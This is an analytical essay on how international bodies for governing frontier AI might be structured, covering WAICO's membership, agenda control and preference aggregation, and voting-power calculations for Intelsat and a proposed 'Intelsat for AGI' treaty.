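The partnership's resources would be modest. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, these would provide roughly half the H100 equivalents the US already had in October 2025, though newer chips would narrow the gap. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to such facilities, about what they expect a single leading cluster to cost in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership couldn't match American spending in the short term. They advise it to bet on promising research and to sell reliability to industries that need to control their AI tools, and they cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as proof that clever design can partly make up for having fewer chips.

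Members that agree to be independent still have a lot to decide. Abecassis and colleagues argue, for instance, that defence planning shouldn't depend on models that a foreign provider can withdraw. A member with a large arms industry would take this as a reason to build military AI together, while a neutral country such as Ireland might refuse to pay for it.

A separate proposal suggests that middle powers form a coalition to prevent superintelligence instead of building frontier AI. They would probably agree on this objective more easily, because most of them have no frontier programme to give up. But the states with the most to give up would be outside the coalition, which would have to pressure them by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or restrict trade, and it might not carry out those threats. The two aims also conflict, because a coalition that is hurrying to catch up will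 struggle to convince Washington that everybody should stop, unless it is building its models partly to trade them away. Abecassis and colleagues describe such models as "valuable cards" for future negotiations, although they don't propose giving them up.

### Open membership and WAICO

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the founding of WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's own AI bodies are based on this principle. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for the UN's scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

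Such bodies can agree on rather little. In the summary of its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that assesses the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Nearly every government can support that because it doesn't commit any of them to do anything.

In September 2026, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other states called for an international agency for AI. The agency is still a proposal, and the US and China announced their bilateral dialogue in the same month. If the agency is to set limits on frontier AI, its supporters will have to decide whether to offer the leading powers special rights or start without those countries.

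The International Seabed Authority shows how hard it is to establish a universal body with real economic power. States created it to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining became possible, but it failed to get the US to join without weighted voting, according to Forethought.

WAICO avoided that difficulty by asking for much less. The RCC, a regional communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these would restrict a Chinese laboratory, which probably makes it easier for China to accept an equal vote.

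According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the founding agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council that makes decisions. The Council's decision rule is fairly conventional. At least two thirds of the member states must attend for a decision to be valid. The Council first tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

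If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision, fewer than half of the members. With everybody present and voting, 13 states could block. No single state, including China, has a veto under this rule. How the organisation would be funded is less clear, since the accounts of the agreement by Xinhua, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the RCC don't mention a funding rule. If it relied on Chinese money, China might have more influence than its one vote in 38.

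In practice, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has been open, at least to states that want to join. The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more states signed two weeks later, among them Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). States that don't want to join may still be able to follow its work, since the Council can grant observer status (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

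But no G7 or EU state was among the 29. Because these states stayed out of an open body, the states that joined decide its objective and what it discusses without them. At its first summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, which an Iranian official said some members received well. Tehran Times reported that another Iranian official used the summit to accuse the US and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed schoolchildren, and called for action against military AI. An American delegation would have fought to keep that off the agenda.

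In June 2026, before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI governance instruments and institutions. Most of the group work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. From public documents, they coded how each one admits members, how developed its machinery is and what it emphasises. For the emphasis they gave each theme 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculated

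orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated the breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal. A selection of their results shows the pattern:

| Body or instrument | Entry | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | Open to all states | 1.00 | +1.0 |
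| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all states | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |

In the study by Guey and colleagues, all four of the bodies and instruments that require shared values lean towards rights and safety, while none of the four that are open to everybody do. They conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development. They describe a choice between cohesion and breadth, in which a broad coalition has to accept vaguer shared norms.

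Size seems to be only part of the explanation, because the BRICS statement comes from a fairly small club of emerging economies but has the same orientation score as WAICO in the paper's own scoring. A narrow group can agree on a clear objective, but whether that objective is safety or development depends on who is in the group.

A score of zero isn't neutral, because the formula adds three themes and subtracts two, so a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether other coders would give the same scores, and that they chose the two axes in advance. They studied 15 of more than a hundred AI governance bodies. They coded WAICO from its founders' early statements but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

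The paper predicted that WAICO would mainly attract developing countries left out of the Western-led bodies, impose no political condition on entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. The list of signatories broadly fits, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies. The paper's score of one out of five for WAICO's institutional structure is already out of date. WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat, a voting rule and a defined membership, so it would earn about four, the same as the Global Partnership. However, a voting rule doesn't guarantee that members will decide anything difficult.

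### The case for a small group and the case against it

Secrecy is a strong argument for a small group if the body builds frontier AI, because each member adds officials and engineers who might leak the model weights or let a spy in. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 17% with nine members and 54% with 38. The body could reduce this risk by giving most members votes but no access to the weights. The argument is weaker for a body that only sets limits, because it doesn't need to hold any weights. But Scher and colleagues warn that inspections could also expose sensitive information.

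A small group can also act faster. The computing thresholds in an AI treaty will need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Two governments could change a threshold in weeks if they agreed, but if dozens of parliaments had to ratify every change, the treaty would fall behind advances in algorithms.

The US and China are both members of ITER, an international project to develop fusion power that also includes Russia, India and the EU. According to Forethought, the EU has about 45% of the votes, compared with 10% for any other member, and many issues require unanimity. ITER is probably only weak evidence that rivals could share an AGI project, because none of its members expects to gain a decisive military advantage by finishing a few months before the others.

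The most serious objection to a small group is that the states outside it will race. MacAskill's group would leave out China, the competitor its members would most want to slow down. If the US and its allies built AGI together and China stayed a few months behind, the project couldn't pause for long without losing its lead, so even cautious members would feel pressure to cut testing.

Excluded states can also build their own institutions. Guey and colleagues read WAICO as an example of what Morse and Keohane (2014) call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states set up a new body to contest the rules of existing ones. The timing gives this reading some support, but China proposed WAICO several months before the US launched Pax Silica, so clubs such as the G7 are more plausible causes than Pax Silica.

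A small group also has less legitimacy, because nine governments that speak for less than a tenth of humanity would decide how much risk the rest should bear. This is a practical problem as well as one of principle, since a government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to admit inspectors or report a hidden data centre. Broad membership doesn't automatically solve this, because a government can sign a universal charter and still feel that its view didn't count. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 84 AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and colleagues (2019), which found that the guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant.

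How broad a body's membership needs to be depends on what the body does. A development project can succeed with a few members if they have the chips and the talent, but a limit on development has to cover every state that could break it. Scher and colleagues' draft is attractive for this purpose because most countries accept the rules while a few revise them. However, the countries without a seat have the most to complain about under this arrangement, and the draft relies on benefits and sanctions to keep them in the agreement.

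A small group could try to reduce the pressure to race by promising to admit others later if they meet published conditions. For China, or any other state close to the frontier, the value of this promise would depend on when it could join. A state admitted after the project had trained its first AGI could not influence how cautiously the members trained it.

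## Turning different preferences into one objective

A jointly governed body needs a rule for turning its members' preferences into one decision, and reasonable rules can give very different results for the same members. Suppose three members must choose how fast to deploy new models, on a scale from 0 (no launches) to 10 (launch every model as soon as it works). A has 52% of the votes and wants 9, B has 30% and wants 4, and C has 18% and wants 2.

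| Rule | Pace |
|---|---|
| Weighted median | 9 |
| Weighted mean | 6.24 |
| Unweighted mean | 5 |
| Unweighted median | 4 |

The median is the position with no more than half of the votes on either side of it. If every member prefers a pace closer to its own ideal, majority voting leads to the median, because any proposal to move away from it would lose. A has more than half of the votes, so the weighted median is A's ideal pace. If each member had one vote, the median would be 4. The mean gives every member some influence. Bodies rarely vote by averaging, but negotiators do something similar when they split the difference.

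### Unanimity and the reversion point

If every member has to agree, each one compares a proposal with the reversion point, which is the outcome if no decision is made. Suppose there are no launches without a decision, so the reversion point is 0. C will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from its ideal of 2 as 0 is. B will accept anything up to 8, and A will accept any pace. All three prefer 2 to anything slower. The efficient agreements, where no change would help one member without hurting another, therefore lie between 2 and 4.

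Now suppose companies can launch freely until the members agree, so the reversion point is 10. That is only one step from A's ideal, so A will accept nothing below 8. B and C would welcome any slower pace but need A's consent, so the efficient agreements lie between 8 and 9. C has a veto in both situations, but a veto protects only members that can accept the result of deadlock, and here that result is the one C likes least.

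The reversion point also matters under a two-thirds rule, where A needs the support of either B or C. If only A can make proposals, it will ask B for the fastest pace that B would still accept:

| Pace without a decision | Fastest pace A can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget puts one proposal to the voters. The worse the reversion point (the outcome if the proposal is rejected) is for the voters, the more the official gains. Voters can therefore be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting the proposal then no longer means having no public service.

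School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposal often got little or no money from the levy. From 1987 to 1990, a district in that position could at least keep the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this safety net made it much harder for districts to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Likewise, B and C would both do better under a charter that let launches continue at a pace of 3 without their consent than under one that stopped all launches until A got its two thirds.

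MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought leaves an important reversion point open because it doesn't specify whether training could go ahead before members approve a "responsible scaling policy". This policy would govern development by tying further progress to safety measures, and it would need two thirds of the votes. If training had to wait, the US would have a strong reason to compromise. If training could go ahead, the other members would need the policy more than the US did and might accept a weak one. The same problem affects the treaty itself, which is an interim arrangement that members are supposed to replace within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If they miss the deadline and the interim terms continue, the US keeps its 52% and has little reason to hurry.

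### Trading one issue for another

A body that decides several issues together can sometimes find a better deal than one that settles each issue separately. Suppose the members also choose how many tenths of the profits to divide equally among themselves. A wants to share 1 tenth, B 3 and C 8. A cares mostly about pace, so it loses 3 points for each step away from its preferred pace and 1 point for each step away from its preferred level of sharing. C cares mostly about sharing, so it loses 1 point per step on pace and 3 per step on sharing. B loses 2 points per step on either issue.

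| Package | Pace | Tenths shared | A loses | B loses | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between A and C | 5.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| A–C trade | 9 | 8 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| A–B deal | 7 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

If A and C meet halfway on both issues, each loses 14 points. If A gets its preferred pace and C gets its preferred sharing, each loses only 7, because A cares more about pace and C cares more about sharing. If C cared equally about both issues, at 2 points per step, it would lose 14 either way and have no reason to trade.

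A small state could in this way let the US decide when to launch in return for a larger share of the profits. But a government that thinks a hasty launch might kill its citizens is unlikely to drop its objection for money. C would also give up its say over the pace now, while the payments would arrive over many years and A might stop making them. A and C have 70% of the votes, so they could pass the trade under a two-thirds rule even though B would fare terribly under it.

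### Why the agenda matters

Bundling issues also makes majority voting less stable. If each member has one vote and the body starts with the split, A and C will vote to replace it with their trade. A and B will then replace that trade with the A–B deal, and B and C will replace the A–B deal with the split. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent.

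In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved that when a majority votes on several issues at once, it is normal for its preferences to cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any outcome to almost any other. The final outcome can even be one that every member likes less than some available alternative.

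This gives power to whoever controls the agenda. In the example, A's favourite package is the A–B deal, B's is the split and C's is the trade. If the members vote on one proposal at a time without thinking ahead, a chair who decides which proposal comes next and when to stop can get any of the three packages adopted.

Thinking ahead doesn't necessarily help members resist this. Suppose A is the chair, the split is in force and there are two rounds of voting. A proposes the A–B deal. B would rather keep the split, but it knows that if it votes no, A will use the last round to propose the trade, which C will support. B would then lose 20 points instead of 10, so it votes yes and A gets its favourite package.

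*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the chair gets its favourite outcome if there are enough rounds of voting and if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. In the standard model, where members prefer outcomes closer to their ideal, the second condition almost always holds when there are three or more issues. It also holds if the chair can offer side payments and no member has a veto. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority, and the chair never has to pay anyone. So a chair can gain by adding issues to a vote, including ones that everybody thought were settled.

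An older and more reassuring paper, *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), found that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the members' views than away from it. Reaching an extreme outcome may take an impractically long series of proposals that swing back and forth, especially if the members' views are spread fairly evenly around a centre. To reach one, the chair also has to know what everyone wants, and members have to vote for proposals they only barely prefer.

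These limits are probably weaker in a small AI body, where the chair knows the few member governments well. The power that Ali and colleagues describe depends on there being a final round of voting, and they cite models in which it shrinks greatly if members can always reopen the question. A planned launch date could easily make one round final.

In MacAskill's project, the US veto would stop other members from using the agenda to force a major decision on the US. The other founders would have to protect themselves by blocking proposals together. The Forethought draft has no rule about who can put a proposal to a vote. This is a significant gap because a US official who wrote the proposals could offer each ally a different deal.

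### Three ways to weigh losses

The members could also agree on a criterion in advance and choose whichever pace does best by it. They might minimise the weighted sum of everybody's losses. They might maximise the Nash product, which multiplies the members' gains over the reversion point, or they might protect the worst-off member by making the largest single loss as small as possible. For C, the smallest member, the differences are large:

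| Criterion | Pace | Distance from C's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, each step costs the same | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted sum, losses grow with the square of the distance | 6.24 | 4.24 |
| Nash product with equal weights, reversion point 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Nash product with equal weights, reversion point 10 | 8.67 | 6.67 |
| Protect the worst-off | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Harsanyi published a well-known argument for the weighted sum in 1955. If a group's preferences meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify its own approach. But the argument doesn't determine the weights, which A and C would disagree about.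 If the weights follow votes and each step counts as the same loss, C has no influence at all.

The Nash product helps C more, since an agreement that gives any member no gain scores zero. How much more it helps depends almost entirely on the reversion point. Protecting the worst-off member gives C as much influence as A, even though C has 18% of the votes. It gives B no influence, since B could want any pace between 2 and 9 without changing the result. It also rewards members for having extreme views.

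A compromise is to maximise the weighted sum but set a floor below which no member may fall. If no member may end up more than 5 steps from its ideal, the pace drops from 9 to 7. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a floor works by giving extra weight to members who would otherwise fall below it.

All of this assumes that members report their preferences honestly, but most of these criteria give them a reason to misreport. Under the weighted mean, C can lower the pace from 6.24 to 5.88 by claiming to want 0. If A claims 10 and the other two claim 0, the pace is 5.2. If the body instead protects the worst-off member, C's claim to want 0 lowers the pace from 5.5 to 4.5. Under the Nash product with a reversion point of 0, C can get the 2 it really wants by claiming to want 1.5.

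The median doesn't have this problem, because members can't move it by exaggerating their positions. But it ignores how strongly they feel, and it works only if their positions fit on a single scale. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if members can rank three or more options in any order, every voting rule without a dictator or an element of chance will sometimes reward a member for misstating their preferences.

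The body could remove any incentive to lie by drawing one member at random, with probability equal to its share of the votes, and doing what that member wants. The average pace would again be 6.24. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a lottery can be arbitrarily bad when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. A lottery would also be a reckless way to decide whether to launch a model that might escape control.

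### Whose values the model learns

These problems also arise when members choose an alignment target. They can vote on the text of a model spec, but developers also train models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a scoring model to their choices, and the AI system learns to produce answers that score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this process as a way of aggregating preferences, because people who disagree about values aren't just making noisy guesses at one correct answer.

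Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with plenty of data and a flexible enough scoring model, the process ranks answers as a Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable, which seems to suit a joint body, although critics say it favours bland answers.

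Whoever chooses the options can also easily manipulate a Borda count. Suppose 100 people judge whether a model should help an official design a legal surveillance programme. Sixty want it to help and 40 want it to refuse, so helping wins. If a second refusal is added that everybody finds slightly worse than the first, and each person gives 2 points to their favourite answer and 1 to the next, helping gets 120 points and the original refusal gets 140. Refusing now wins even though nobody has changed their mind. The company that trains the model usually generates the candidate answers, so it has some of the power a chair has over a committee's agenda.

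The weights also depend on who does the rating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, standard training has the same effect on average as answering each request the way a randomly chosen rater would. If a contractor recruits 80% of its raters in one member country, that country's values therefore get far more influence than its votes would give it. Further training can make this worse because, as Halpern and colleagues note, strong optimisation can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

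A joint body that wanted to use a fairer criterion, such as the Nash product, would need better data. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The weighted sum treats them as equal, while the Nash product favors the first. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population that barely cares from one split into two passionate camps, so it can't apply the Nash product. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

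Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some people were worse off under each of the utilitarian optimum, standard training and the lottery than they would have been with a model that picked answers at random. A floor can prevent this, but it lowers the average benefit, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The test simplified people's preferences to 15 features, and governments have more to gain from misreporting than chatbot raters do. Still, a joint body could use the method to show each member how much it would lose under a given set of weights or floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights or floors.

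AI could also help members write the spec. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator that proposes compromise texts to groups with different ideal documents, such as a community constitution. The groups merge around a text if enough of their members accept it, and in simulations they converged on one with majority support. But the design assumes the mediator has access to everyone's preferences, and whoever builds the mediator influences which compromises the members see.

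### Vague missions

Members that can't agree on a pace or a mission can still sign a charter that calls for "an appropriate pace" or "the benefit of all humanity." Such vague wording is often a sensible compromise, because the founders would be writing rules for systems that don't exist yet, and some of their disagreements may never matter. MacAskill wants his project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, which is a good reason to leave some terms undefined.

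Defining an objective doesn't always settle disagreements about it. MacAskill's draft, published by Forethought, defines "beneficial" AGI partly as AGI that protects individual rights and helps people live "longer, happier and more flourishing lives". A government that values public order above privacy could accept this definition as easily as one that values privacy more. The draft's definition of "secure" is much more precise, requiring that nobody can steal the models even with a state-level cyberattack. Precision is probably easier here because every founding member wants to prevent theft.

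Vague wording is dangerous because it changes who settles the disagreement. Every state can refuse to sign during the founding talks, but after that the body interprets the words under its own voting rules. If nothing can launch without a charter, C can hold the pace to 4 or less during the negotiations. If C instead accepts "an appropriate pace" and launches then need only a simple majority, A can set the pace at 9.

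C loses less from the vague wording if A could have launched alone at that pace. Even then, C might have got a larger share of the profits in return for openly agreeing to the pace. MacAskill's two-thirds rule partly avoids the problem for launches and for constraints on the model spec. But starting a training run isn't on his list of major decisions, so the US could presumably use its 52% of the vote to decide that the next, larger run was "for the benefit of all humanity".

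## Vote weights and majority thresholds

When a charter leaves a question to a vote, each member's influence depends on how many votes it holds and how many votes a decision needs. A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. In the earlier example of three members with 52, 30 and 18 votes, the member with 30 has no voting power under a simple majority, because the member with 52 can decide every vote alone.

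### Two ways to measure voting power

The American lawyer John Banzhaf published the index that now carries his name in 1965. It starts from the winning groups, meaning the combinations of members that can pass a decision together. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. If member i is critical to ηᵢ winning groups, its normalised Banzhaf index is its share of all the critical cases:

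βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. Suppose the members come to support a proposal one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. With n members there are n! possible orders, and the index is the share of those orders in which member i is pivotal:

φᵢ = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

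If the three members are A, B and C and a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the winning groups are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all three groups, while B and C are each critical only when alone with A. That makes five critical cases, so the Banzhaf index gives A 60% and the others 20% each. A is pivotal when it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so the Shapley–Shubik index gives A 66.7% and the others 16.7% each. B and C have equal power on both indices, although B has far more votes.

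If the threshold changes, the power changes too, even though the votes stay the same:

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Banzhaf index (A, B, C) | Shapley–Shubik index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | A alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Two thirds | A with B or C | 60%, 20%, 20% | 66.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% |
| Three quarters | A with B | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 85% | All three | 33.3% each | 33.3% each |

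Raising the threshold can reduce or increase the smallest member's power. C has some power at two thirds, none at three quarters, and as much as A at 85%.

This kind of mistake occurred in the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote on such a proposal could change the result only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes for it, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

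### Intelsat's first voting rule

Intelsat is the most useful historical case because MacAskill based his proposed AGI project on it and its members replaced their voting rule with a very different one within a decade.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the US shared a satellite system it could have built alone. The US wanted a quick victory in the space race, where the Soviet Union was ahead. It also wanted to win over developing countries by bringing them satellite service, and imposing a system would have undermined that goal. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries. The US committed to a joint system before it consulted any partner, so foreign pressure doesn't explain the choice.

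The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. They then negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. The US was content with this because it was faster than negotiating with each country, but it insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

The founders based votes on expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. Even a formula based on use requires someone to decide what counts as use. A body that weighted votes by computing power would have a similar argument about whether an American company's data centre in Norway counts for Norway or the US.

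The treaty text in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the founders these votes:

| Founders | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Fifteen European signatories | 30.5 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

Forethought puts the US share at 60.1%, but the vote shares in the treaty add up to 100% only if the US share is 61.0%. The difference matters because newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. If newcomers received the full 17%, a US share of 61.0% would fall to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, while a share of 60.1% would fall to 49.9% and the US would lose its majority.

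Intelsat's governing committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, it decided ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast, so the US could decide them alone. The other members' only protection on these questions was the quorum, which required the presence of representatives with at least 8.5 votes besides those of the US.

Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite system, had a stricter rule: the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes out of 100. The US could block any of these decisions because the other members had only 39 votes between them. To pass one, it needed some European support, since Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes. If the committee hadn't decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for a few of these questions, mainly those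 needed to get the first satellites working. The US could then win with exactly the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, but not with Britain's 8.4 alone.

If the Europeans voted as one, the 60-day rule greatly changed the balance:

| | US | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, first 60 days | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Banzhaf index, after 60 days | 47.4% | 36.8% | 5.3% |
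| Shapley–Shubik index, first 60 days | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shapley–Shubik index, after 60 days | 55% | 30% | 5% |

The Europeans could delay a decision for 60 days, but after that the US could go ahead without them. According to Forethought's overview of voting rules, Britain had successfully pushed for European countries to be free to vote separately. This helped the US, which could get the 12.5 votes it needed from Britain and France alone.

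New members weakened Europe further. Once newcomers with representation held about 4.4 votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the 12.5 votes, and a united Europe could no longer block anything. The 17% limit protected the American majority, but the treaty had no similar protection for Europe's ability to block.

Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously despite these rules. The members may have mostly agreed, compromise may have mattered more than votes, or everyone may have known how a vote would turn out and settled accordingly. The unanimous decisions are consistent with each of these explanations, so on their own they are weak evidence that the allies had much influence.

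### Why the US lost its veto

The 1964 agreement was temporary, and the members met in Washington in 1969 to negotiate a permanent one. By then Intelsat had 67 members. In INTELSAT's *Committee I* (1969), Switzerland pointed out that about half the members of the International Telecommunication Union still hadn't been able to join. Canada wanted policy-making to take everybody's aspirations into account equitably, and proposed an assembly of all member governments.

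Kuwait criticised the weights more directly. It accepted that a member with a larger financial stake should have a greater say, but argued that if investment and votes were based on use, fewer than ten countries would control more than two thirds of the shares (INTELSAT, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference*, 1969).

The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, still based votes on use but capped any governor's share at 40% of the board's votes, according to the text of *Article IX* reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA. The other governors divided the excess equally, which increased the smallest governors' votes by the largest proportion. With 20 governors, one with half the votes would lose 10 percentage points, and each of the other 19 would gain about half a point.

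For important decisions, the board still tried for unanimity. If that failed, a decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the other 17 governors could therefore overrule the US and two allies. The cap alone wouldn't have made this possible, because a member with 40% of the votes can still block a decision that needs two thirds.

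The measured effect of this change differs greatly between the indices. Suppose the US has 40% of the votes and the other 19 governors share the rest equally. Adding the all-but-three rule to the two-thirds rule reduces the US's Shapley–Shubik index from 55% to 40%. Its Banzhaf index barely moves, from 29.9% to 29.8%, because 17 of the other 19 governors agree in very few of the possible combinations. But a small state would want the rule for exactly those disputes in which nearly everybody opposes the largest member.

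The board's chairman determined which decisions were important, but two thirds of the governors, with one vote each, could overrule him. MacAskill's draft treaty has no such procedure. If a simple majority of votes is enough to classify a decision, the US could use its majority to classify a difficult question as ordinary and then decide it alone.

### The voting rule of "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought gives the US 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% together, reserves 10% for countries in good standing, and leaves 23% for later investors. Investors vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies and individuals, who can't vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone.

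In MacAskill's summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty requires only the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it could remove the limit on American power, because companies' shares carry no votes.

If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity can carry votes. The US then has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just above two thirds. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive in addition to those for non-members, which suggests that the 10% would be silent. There are four main possibilities:

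| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Total votes | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Governments | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |

If the reserved equity carries votes, other governments need to buy only slightly more than 1 of the 23 points to stop the US from acting alone. If it doesn't, they need to buy more than 11. But MacAskill wants to sell this equity in stages. Until governments have bought enough of it, the US can pass major decisions alone, including the choice of company to build AGI and the first constraints on the AGI's values, and these early decisions may be the hardest to change later.

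Even after the sales, the US could bypass the other founders. If governments hold all the equity for sale and the reserved 10% doesn't vote, the US needs 8 more votes to reach two thirds. One friendly government that had bought 8% of the equity could provide them. Under the draft treaty, a launch could go ahead despite objections from Germany and Japan.

The draft could also be read the opposite way, with two thirds meaning two thirds of all the equity, including shares that carry no votes. If companies bought the 23% and the reserved 10% didn't vote, the nine founders would have 67% between them, just enough to pass anything. Assuming the eight smaller founders held 1.875% each, any one of them would then have a veto. Depending on the reading, New Zealand could have no power or as much power to block as the US.

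The eight might not divide their 15% equally. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% of the equity, which is below the 1% of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board of governors. The draft should therefore specify both how the eight divide their equity and what "two thirds" refers to.

Adding the founder condition from MacAskill's summary solves most of these problems. A major decision then needs six of the nine founders, and the US has to be one of them because the others lack the votes. So it needs the US and at least five of the other eight. There are 93 ways to choose five or more countries out of eight, and the US is critical to all 93 winning groups. Each other founder is critical only when exactly five of the eight agree and it is one of the five, which happens in 35 groups. The Banzhaf index is therefore

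US: 93 / (93 + 8 × 35) = 93 / 373 = 24.9%

Each other founder: 35 / 373 = 9.4%

In the Shapley–Shubik calculation, the US is pivotal if it comes sixth or later among the nine, which happens in four ninths of the orders, or 44.4%. The other eight divide the rest equally, at 6.9% each.

These figures assume that the US and any five other founders also have two thirds of the votes. If the smaller founders have equal shares, this is true in every case in the table except the one with 100 votes, where the six would have only 61.4 and would need the help of other founders or later investors.

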